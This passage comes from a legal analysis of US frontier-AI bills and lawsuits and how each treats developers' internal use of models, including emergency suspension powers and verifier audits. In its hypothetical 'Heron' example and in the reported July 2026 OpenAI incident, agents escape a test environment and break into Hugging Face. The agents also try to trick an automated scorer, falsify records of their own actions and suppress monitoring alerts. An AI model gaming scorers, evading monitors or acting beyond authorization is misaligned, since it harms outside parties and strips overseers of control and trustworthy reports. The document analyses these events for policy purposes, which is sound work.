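The federal RISE Act, which is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, is the most product-centered of these bills. Sen. Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in June 2025, and PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)* lists it as still in the Senate Commerce Committee. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors by "an artificial intelligence product when used by a learned professional" providing services to a client. A learned professional is someone with a license or similar authorization,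 such as a doctor or lawyer. The immunity would override state-law claims but would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

For example, a patient whose doctor relied on the released Heron to read a scan could not sue Heron's developer over a misreading if the developer had met the bill's conditions. The hospital whose network Heron damaged in March could still sue, because no professional was using Heron to serve a client.

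The protection might cover some internal use. If a lawyer on the developer's staff uses Heron to draft a contract, the company is the lawyer's client, and Heron's mistake might qualify as an error. But the company wouldn't sue itself over that mistake. The protection also wouldn't apply to most of the staff who write training code with Heron, because they don't need a professional license for that work.

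In return for immunity, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before "deployment," which the bill doesn't define. The *model card* describes the training data, tests, intended uses and limitations. The *model specification* contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including hidden system prompts, the guidance given to human raters, and any guiding document used in training, even where one AI system trains another. If Heron trains its successor, the public could read the principles that guided the work, but only when the successor became a product. The specification wouldn't have to cover what else Heron had done inside the company.

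The developer has 30 days to update these documents after it deploys a new version or discovers "a new and material failure mode" affecting the product. If staff testing an unreleased version find such a failure mode and the public product shares it, the company must disclose it publicly or risk losing immunity for harm that the omission causes. A flaw that affects only the unreleased version would not trigger an update.

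### Starting with products

The sponsors' public arguments are about products that people already use. Connecticut Rep. David Rutigliano, quoted by Fathom, argued that residents need confidence that someone independent has evaluated AI systems for safety, and that businesses need predictable rules. Sen. James Maroney, who championed the pilot, thinks outside experts can keep up with AI better than fixed regulations can.

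Senator Cynthia Lummis argues that professionals should remain responsible for the advice they give, and that they need information about an AI tool to use it well. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) stresses that the bill is not "blanket immunity for AI." Her account of how to divide blame between a toolmaker and a professional is reasonable, but it assumes that the toolmaker has released the tool.

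Starting with products is also practical because a new IVO can compare several medical or hiring tools and learn which tests predict problems, while each frontier developer's internal setup is different and secret. Even for products, the Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects HB 628 to affect very few lawsuits in the near term. None of the sponsors argued that internal models are safe or that verifiers should exclude them.

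Researchers who study internal use see the risks differently, though they were writing about AI regulation in general, not these bills. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could automate its AI research with a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, and lose control of later systems before outsiders knew anything was wrong. A check at release would come too late to prevent that. It might also miss the cause of flaws that a public model inherits from internal use, the "upstream" effect that Kwon and Casper describe.

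Only some of these bills are limited to products. The RISE Act depends on an outside professional having a client, and the main Illinois conditions depend on a release. The wording in Ohio, Minnesota and Connecticut is broad enough to cover a model that only staff can run, but developers have no strong reason to submit one. As with SB 813, certification is of little use for a model without customers. Protection from lawsuits would be useful if the model might escape, but to get it the developer would have to show an outsider its most secret work.

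If the company does not participate, an injured hospital keeps its ordinary negligence claim, but no verifier inspects the model early. Connecticut will have the first chance to measure how much early inspection is lost this way, because its Department of Consumer Protection must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028 and may consider how much industry participated. If the department counts only the companies that joined, a developer that submitted a customer chatbot but not its strongest internal model will look like a full participant.

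## The FRONTIER Act and other proposals for compulsory audits

The voluntary bills let a developer decide whether any verifier sees its internal models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO to assess the risks of both the models that only staff use and those on sale.

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It went to two House committees that day, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

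### Who would need a verifier

The bill sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including their affiliates' figures. A *very large* frontier developer has revenue of more than $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. For a *large* one, the figures are $50 million and $1 billion. A company must meet both conditions to fall into either class. Three invented labs show the effect:

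| Lab | Revenue | AI spending | Class | Main duties that reach internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | $20 million | $8 billion | Neither | Incident reports |
| Birch | $2 billion | $12 billion | Large | Also a safety framework, a yearly compliance audit and a risk summary every three months |
| Cedar | $9 billion | $20 billion | Very large | All of Birch's duties, plus continuing assessment by an IVO |

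The revenue threshold for a large developer works out to about $17 million a year, far below the $500 million in California's SB 53, so fewer companies could avoid it by keeping sales low. Aspen's revenue is still too low to meet it, even though the company has spent $8 billion and may have a very dangerous internal model. Aspen would count as large if the bill required developers to meet only one of its two conditions.

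Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, likes the act's narrow coverage. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, he argues that the act focuses on a "handful of companies" and spares startups unnecessary red tape. That seems reasonable for small firms, but Aspen is not a small firm.

The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security, who would run the system, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If a model below the computing threshold became as dangerous as today's frontier models, only Congress could bring it under the act.

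### What the IVO would assess

Section 5(b) requires the IVO to assess the developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and handling of the risks it finds. Its last sentence extends every duty of assessment, monitoring, reporting and corrective action to catastrophic risks from the developer's "internal use of frontier models." The sentence doesn't include the word "extensively," so Cedar couldn't argue that a small trial by its staff isn't covered.

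The IVO would also judge whether the framework is good enough. The yearly compliance audit only checks whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a vague framework can pass easily. An IVO could report that Cedar's framework was inadequate even if Cedar had followed it fully.

The standard is whether safeguards are adequate to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is harder to apply to an internal model. Suppose Cedar built Heron and uses it only internally. Most of Heron's immediate benefits go to Cedar through faster research, while outsiders bear much of the risk. The standard doesn't specify whose benefits count, so Cedar could argue that a better successor justifies considerable risk.

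Section 5(e) gives the IVO the right of access that the voluntary bills lack. Cedar would have to provide "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary for the work. The clause doesn't mention weights or checkpoints, but an IVO could probably insist on running Heron if it could not otherwise judge Cedar's safeguards. Cedar could impose reasonable security rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access, and refusing access could cost Cedar up to $1 million a day.

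The IVO must ask for access, and Cedar has no separate duty to tell it about each new model. But an IVO that monitors the company continuously can ask for a list of every model staff are running and for regular updates.

### Reports, and what follows them

The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and Cedar at the same time. Cedar would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Cedar would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The public might therefore learn something about Cedar's internal use twice a year, although Cedar could redact trade secrets, perhaps including Heron's existence.

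Suppose the IVO reports in January that Cedar's test environments are secure, and Heron escapes from one in March. Cedar must tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has lost control of the model, even if nobody is hurt. The IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that its January finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can also order an ad hoc assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether Cedar has made corrections, or follow up on an incident.

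The bill does less to make Cedar follow the IVO's advice. Cedar must describe what it has done or intends to do in response, but the penalty clause doesn't cover failing to make the recommended corrections. Commerce's rules for IVOs must address "circumstances mandating corrective action," which might fill this gap. If they don't, the main legal way to stop Heron is an emergency order.

King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing experts instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. This approach is flexible, which suits internal use, where companies' systems differ and change quickly. Fathom, which also sponsored SB 813, calls the bill the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification of frontier AI.

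But the first IVO report could take a long time. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, Commerce would have until June 30 to write its licensing rules. If it licensed an IVO with room for new clients that day, Cedar would have another year to hire one, and the first required report might not arrive until the end of 2028. By then, Cedar might have used several generations of internal models.

### Suspending internal use

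Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power applies to every frontier developer, including Aspen. An order could, for example, bar Heron from launching training runs but still let staff use it to write billing software.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on Cedar on April 1. The secretary would normally have to give Cedar notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the risk were too urgent. Cedar has until April 11 to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The provisional order lapses by May 16. The secretary must issue a final order before then to keep Heron suspended. A final order lasts up to 90 days and is renewable.

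Cedar couldn't challenge the provisional order in court until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Commerce would therefore have several weeks to act before a judge reviewed its reasons. But if the secretary let the provisional order lapse, he or she would need materially different facts to issue a second one against the same use.

An order against Heron would normally cover fine-tuned versions of it. It would also cover any model developed after the order and trained in substantial part on Heron's outputs, including a small distilled copy. It wouldn't automatically cover a successor that Cedar finished training in March, so the secretary would have to name that model as well. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

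The secretary would need evidence, but the bill gives Commerce no right to test Heron. Cedar's IVO would have 72 hours to refer the matter after finding that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Aspen has no IVO, so Commerce might have to rely on the company's own incident reports or on a worried employee, to whom the bill gives no whistleblower protection.

### Wording that still depends on release

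The bill keeps SB 53's definition of "deploy" and ties the transparency report to it, so the report on Heron would still come in July. If Cedar gave Heron to a few partners in April under confidentiality terms adopted for security reasons, it could delay publishing the report but would have to send it to the Under Secretary.

A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a model "is deployed," such as a new feature. Suppose Cedar removes Heron's safeguards in October for a version that only staff use. That could increase the risk considerably, but it wouldn't meet the definition or require a new transparency report. The IVO, however, must file a supplemental report if any "material changes to a frontier model" undermine its earlier findings, whether or not customers can use the changed model.

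The ban on false statements is narrower than SB 53's because it covers only transparency reports. General federal law makes it a crime to lie to an agency. That law would cover the summaries sent to Commerce but not a blog post about internal models.

A large developer must keep an unredacted copy of its yearly compliance audit for as long as one of its frontier models "is deployed, plus 5 years." The deployment condition makes little difference to Cedar, which sells other frontier models. But if Birch earned its revenue from smaller models and kept every frontier model internal, it could argue that the retention period never started. The retention rule for IVO assessments doesn't have this problem because it runs for at least five years after each assessment ends.

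The definition of a foundation model may cause more trouble because it covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce," probably because the bill rests on Congress's power to regulate commerce. A company that runs Heron to build products for the national market is probably using it in commerce. A finished checkpoint that nobody has run may not qualify, even though the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storage. A company could use that argument to deny an IVO access to a model until staff began using it.

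### What developers would get in return

The FRONTIER Act gives developers no immunity from lawsuits and no presumption that they were careful. Section 5(q), "Immunity from suit," protects the IVO. It blocks claims for losses when a catastrophic risk from a model the IVO assessed leads to harm, as long as the IVO held a license when it assessed the model.

For example, suppose a careless IVO approves Cedar's safeguards, and Heron then escapes and seriously injures 60 hospital patients. The patients could sue Cedar under ordinary state law. To sue the IVO, they would need clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct caused their injuries. If Heron instead destroyed $2 billion of property without hurting anyone, the owners couldn't sue the IVO even for willful misconduct, because the exception covers only death and serious physical injury.

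Some protection for IVOs makes sense, since few firms would accept the work if one mistake could lead to claims far larger than their fees. The bill relies on licensing to keep IVOs careful. Commerce must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified don't reach the required level of safety, unless the IVO identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored. This gives an IVO a reason to put its concerns about internal models in writing.

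Developers would get two other kinds of relief, one of which is a limit on federal power. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's work because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an order issued under another law because of such a risk. Oddly, the limit wouldn't apply to an official who acts because of a less urgent danger.

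The other is preemption of state law. Under Section 9, a state could not adopt or enforce a rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The definition of a developer includes a company that builds models for "internal use," so a company that never releases anything would also benefit.

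The bill doesn't define "new". The word could refer to obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, which would leave SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in place. But the bill also bars states from enforcing such rules, which suggests that the sponsors meant to cover existing laws too. If so, the bill would probably displace both states' internal-use summaries, because they describe how developers assess catastrophic risk.

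Stronger federal duties would then replace Cedar's weaker state ones. But a smaller company might escape regulation of its internal use. A company that earned $600 million last year but has spent only $700 million on AI in the past 36 months is a large frontier developer under SB 53, but not under the FRONTIER Act. It would no longer owe California a framework or summaries, and wouldn't owe them to Commerce either.

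Even for Cedar, existing state rules could lose their force before the federal ones take effect, because Section 9 has no delayed start date, while the federal framework requirement begins a year after the bill becomes law.

States would keep some useful powers. Section 9 probably wouldn't block a state ban on dangerous internal use, like the one New York repealed, because such a ban isn't a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. State whistleblower laws also seem safe, because the bill preempts rules about disclosure "by a developer," not by its employees.

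The injured hospital could probably still bring a negligence claim, because section 9 preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. Cedar might cite *Riegel*, in which the Supreme Court treated common-law duties as state "requirements" that federal law could preempt. That argument looks weak here because negligence law applies to everyone, but a sentence expressly preserving common-law claims would have ruled it out.

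### The June draft and its bar on state "development" laws

The sponsors' earlier proposal did include such a sentence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The FRONTIER Act is a separate bill developed from the draft's part on frontier models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

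The June draft would have required an IVO for any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a much lower threshold than the July bill's. It would also have required a developer's framework to explain how the developer managed catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The FRONTIER Act omits that requirement. Birch's framework would have to explain how Birch decides whether to use a model internally, but not necessarily how it controls the model afterward. The Under Secretary could restore the requirement through the minimum standards for frameworks.

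In other ways, the July bill is stronger on internal use. The June draft would have required the government to create a channel for reports on internal use, but it didn't require developers to send any. It didn't provide for emergency orders, and its section on IVOs didn't mention internal use. It did protect whistleblowers, both employees and contractors.

Its most disputed provision was a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The bar might have displaced state duties on internal use, depending on when development ends. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds. States could still have regulated what happened "upon or after the deployment" of a model.

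For this section only, the draft defined "deploy" as making a model "available for use, copying, or combination with other software." Unlike the draft's general definition, this one doesn't mention a third party. If making Heron available to Cedar's own staff is enough, Cedar deploys it on January 1. If deployment means release to outsiders, everything Cedar does with Heron before July could count as development.

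| State rule | If staff use counts as deployment | If only outside release counts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review before staff start using Heron | Barred | Barred |
| Summary of risks from Heron's internal use, January to June | Allowed | Probably barred |
| Report on Heron's escape in March | Allowed | Probably barred |
| Limits on using Heron to train its successor | Probably barred | Probably barred |
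| The hospital's negligence claim | Allowed | Allowed |

The first reading seems better, because the drafters mentioned a third party in one definition and left it out of the other. But even on that reading, a state probably couldn't regulate one of the most important internal uses, which is having Heron train its successor. Cedar would be using one model and developing another, and a state rule about that work would probably count as regulating the successor's development. On the second reading, a model that Cedar never released would not be subject to these state rules until the bar expired.

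The draft justified the bar by calling AI development a matter of national economic significance that needs uniform federal oversight. Critics thought states would give up too much power. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but considers it "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already drawn significant criticism for the idea.

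Bullock's objection is persuasive for internal use. The draft also gave developers a year to hire an IVO and ended its federal duties after three years, so states would have given up their rules for three years in return for about two years of required federal audits. The July bill limits preemption to fewer subjects but makes it permanent, so Congress would have to act again if the federal system worked badly.

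### Illinois SB 315

Illinois already has a law that requires audits. Gov. JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

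Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law's definitions and structure as closely tracking those of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. If the Illinois law also treats internal use the same way, Heron's maker must address internal use in its framework from January, but the model does not count as deployed until people outside the company get it. The auditor would then check whether the company handled Heron as it promised in its framework.

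Law firms describe the audits differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to independent safety audits of frontier AI models, which suggests that an auditor tests each model. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly audit of the developer's compliance. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) also describes audits that check companies against their own standards. In such an audit, as in SB 813's covered audits, the auditor might never run Heron. Yearly audits could also miss an internal model that a company starts using and retires between them.

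The NYU center presents the audits as a way to make companies prove that they keep their safety commitments, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the tech industry's lobbying against the law. Levi and colleagues place SB 315 in an emerging patchwork of state laws, the problem that federal preemption is supposed to solve. SB 315 addresses the same problem at the local level. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that it prevents local governments from regulating AI, so a developer in Chicago doesn't have to worry about a separate city rule on internal models.

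If the FRONTIER Act preempted existing state laws, the Illinois audit requirement would be among the first displaced, because outside auditing is one of the Act's three subjects. Companies that qualify as large under the bill would instead face a closely similar federal compliance audit.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate labs and their frontier models. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of a listed kind, it would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

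According to Bot Mutiny, the government could block a model's "release or use" only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) mentions only the power to block a release. If "use" includes the developer's own use, the government could stop staff from running Heron in March, but if it means only use by customers, the government could not apply this power to Heron until July.

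Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators wouldn't need a license, and the government would have to convince a court that a model is dangerous before blocking it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could suspend Heron first and defend the decision later. Suspending first is especially useful for an internal model, because most of the evidence is inside the company and a court case could take too long to avert the danger. Going to court first would better protect a developer from a mistaken order.

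An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. Critics focused on how little the government could do. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) finds the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. A milder version of this complaint applies to the FRONTIER Act, which also closes off other federal routes to stopping a model, but its own route is faster.

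The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to do this without passing a "rigorous" federal law, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. After the backlash, the company called the draft's preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, Stanciuc reports.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the company's existing ideas into legislative language and left out some things it would ultimately like to see in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that circulating a bill shows lawmakers what a company is asking for.

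## How each law would treat the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, much as the invented Heron did in the hospital example. No court has ruled on how the American laws and bills apply to the break-in, so any answer is an inference from their wording.

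### The models behind the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking so that it could measure their full ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for the evaluation group METR and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

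Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had earlier written that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. The difference probably matters little legally, since OpenAI had not authorized the agents to do either.

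OpenAI's August technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face to July 11–13. The agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a physical injury.

The main model in the attack was a research prototype that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never intended to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, running internally without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI gives no computing figure for the prototype, but it was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it presumably exceeds the 10^26 threshold.

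### Whether OpenAI had to report it

California's SB 53 was already in force, but its clauses on actual harm don't seem to cover the break-in. The loss of control was not reportable in itself because there was no known injury, and the losses appear to be far below the law's $1 billion threshold. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

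It is less clear whether the clause on models that deceive their developer applies, because that clause requires increased catastrophic risk but no actual harm. The clause excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior."

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. The exclusion applies only to the deception clause, and its phrase "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer, whereas ExploitGym tests hacking. If a hacking test excused any deception that happened during it, developers could avoid reporting much of what they catch in testing. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test does elicit attempts to get around controls.

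The agents engaged in some deception. Wijk and colleagues found that they worked on ways to falsify or delete the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small-scale. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the scorer, and OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test isn't the same as subverting the company's monitoring. The attorney general could argue that a monitor relies on those same records, and that falsifying them during an attack on a real company shows increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could probably have justified not filing a report, but the question is less settled than KQED's account suggests.

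A later disclosure fits the clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If staff were using those agents for ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply, though the event would still have to meet the clause's other conditions.

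New York's original RAISE Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the July attack. The act defined a safety incident by evidence of an increased risk of critical harm and did not require actual harm. Hundreds of agents breaking into an outside company looks like such evidence, although OpenAI could have argued that the attack fell far short of the act's threshold for critical harm. Under the amended act, as under California's law, the duty to report would depend mostly on whether the attack involved deception.

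The FRONTIER Act would cover the break-in most clearly, because its duty to report a loss of control applies even without an injury. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. By July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, the company clearly had good reason to believe it had lost control of them.

OpenAI arguably had good reason much earlier. It describes several warnings, and the reporting deadline would depend on which one a court treated as the discovery of an incident.

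| What OpenAI's staff learned | Date | 72-hour deadline (New York, FRONTIER Act) | 15-day deadline (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | About May 26 | May 29 | June 10 |
| An alert leads responders to the message board | June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| Agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service | July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
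| OpenAI's agents may be behind the Hugging Face attack | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

In June, on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. On July 5, the company took the compromised service offline. It made some fixes and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood why the message board was significant.

A 72-hour deadline running from July 5 would have expired three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face. To meet it, someone at OpenAI would have had to decide whether the company had lost control of a model. That might have brought the problem to senior staff before the tests resumed, even if the official who received the report did not act in time. Under SB 53's 15-day deadline, a report on the same discovery could have arrived as late as a week after the attack ended.

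The FRONTIER Act's continuing assessments might also have helped. OpenAI would almost certainly count as a very large developer, so a licensed verifier could have demanded the June and July incident records if it knew about the incidents or had a standing request for such records.

### What protection would have done for OpenAI

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, could sue for negligence, arguing that OpenAI tested dangerous models in an environment it knew was faulty. But California courts generally don't award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so Hugging Face would have to show property damage or find an exception. Stolen data and staff time spent responding may not be enough.

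Hugging Face could also sue under California's computer crime law, which lets the owner of a computer system recover losses from unauthorized access. That law requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, and OpenAI would presumably answer that it didn't know what its agents were doing. Hugging Face's terms of service might also support a contract claim, since OpenAI was a customer.

If California had enacted the May 2025 version of SB 813, and Hugging Face proved property damage, OpenAI would have needed a certificate for the prototype from before the attack to be presumed to have taken reasonable care. It would have had little reason to seek one for a model that only a few employees used. A certificate for the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol might not have covered the same model without its safeguards.

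Even with the right certificate, OpenAI might not have qualified, because on a narrow reading of the bill it never deployed the prototype. Hugging Face could also have rebutted the presumption with evidence, and OpenAI has published a good deal of it. A jury would learn that responders found the message board in June and let the test continue, and that OpenAI restarted evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service.

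If OpenAI had held a certificate under the bill's March 2025 version, it would have won unless Hugging Face proved intentional misconduct. If a verifier had approved the prototype under Ohio's HB 628, Hugging Face would have had to show more than ordinary carelessness, such as recklessness. OpenAI had made some fixes before restarting the tests, which might have shown that it was careless but not reckless.

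In a similar case after the enacted SB 813 takes effect, the clause would apply even to a prototype that never left the company, but an audit would be only one piece of evidence. If an auditor had approved OpenAI's test environment in April, the jury could treat the audit as a sign of care, but would probably give more weight to what the company did after its own staff found problems in June and July.

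Another California law covers internal use because it applies whether or not a model has been released. Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." Even with that defense barred, Hugging Face would have to show carelessness in a negligence suit or knowledge under the computer crime law.

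### The lawsuits over the break-in

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first suit over the break-in, against OpenAI in San Francisco (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face was not taking action, for what he called "structural reasons." He didn't explain those reasons in the quoted remarks, but one may be that Hugging Face values its relationship with OpenAI, which had given it access to a program for cyber defenders.

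LASST argues that OpenAI broke the computer crime law and cites section 1714.46 to block the defense that the agents acted on their own. It wants court orders, including one that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, directly or through agents. It does not seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

Knowledge may be the hardest thing for LASST to prove. Some agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but it is unclear whether a court would treat an agent's knowledge as the company's. The warnings in May and June may be better evidence, since humans at OpenAI saw them.

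LASST also has to show that it was itself injured. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the attack instead of doing other work. California's highest court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. LASST's argument is therefore plausible, but it is indirect because the servers belonged to someone else.

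California's suit, filed on November 16, doesn't need an injured plaintiff. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," saying the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

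The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Both laws long predate frontier AI, and neither requires a developer to have released a model. Bonta may have preferred them because they allow stronger remedies than the penalties in SB 53. Xinhua reports that he wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money and the surrender of profits. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the competition law. The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations, for example by incident or by person misled.

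According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after hearing about the attack from Hugging Face. In OpenAI's somewhat different account, Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day that its agents were probably involved. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, which is bad for OpenAI if the case depends on whether it monitored its tests adequately.

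OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. These improvements may persuade a judge that some of the orders California wants are unnecessary, but they don't address the allegation that OpenAI misled people before July. Pusateri's point that every major lab has identified the problem could also make the attack look more foreseeable.

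### Incidents that leave nobody to sue

On July 19, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model gained administrator control over part of the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. The immediate victim was OpenAI, so no outsider had an obvious claim for damages. Protection from lawsuits would not have helped OpenAI in this case, and the threat of a lawsuit gave it no reason to prevent the intrusion.

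The same event could matter a great deal for safety, because an internal model that controls research systems might interfere with the tests or training of later models. Ordinary negligence law doesn't compensate people for having faced that risk. The FRONTIER Act would probably require OpenAI to report the event, but SB 53 would require a report only if the event met the conditions of its deception clause.

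Such incidents may be common. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. If so, some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but others may have affected outsiders, who can't sue a developer if they don't know its agent caused the problem.

A public nuisance claim can partly fill this gap because the state can ask a judge to stop a danger before it injures anyone. But the state must first learn of the danger, and California opened its investigation only after the Hugging Face attack became public. Iowa's attorney general responded to the attack on August 3 by leading 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena three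 weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

Florida has asked for the most direct limit on internal work. In September, its attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, Bot Mutiny reports. The request was part of a suit filed in June, before the break-in. If a judge granted it, overseers could be involved long before a model's release, though their access would depend on the terms of the order.

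### Europe's exemption for research

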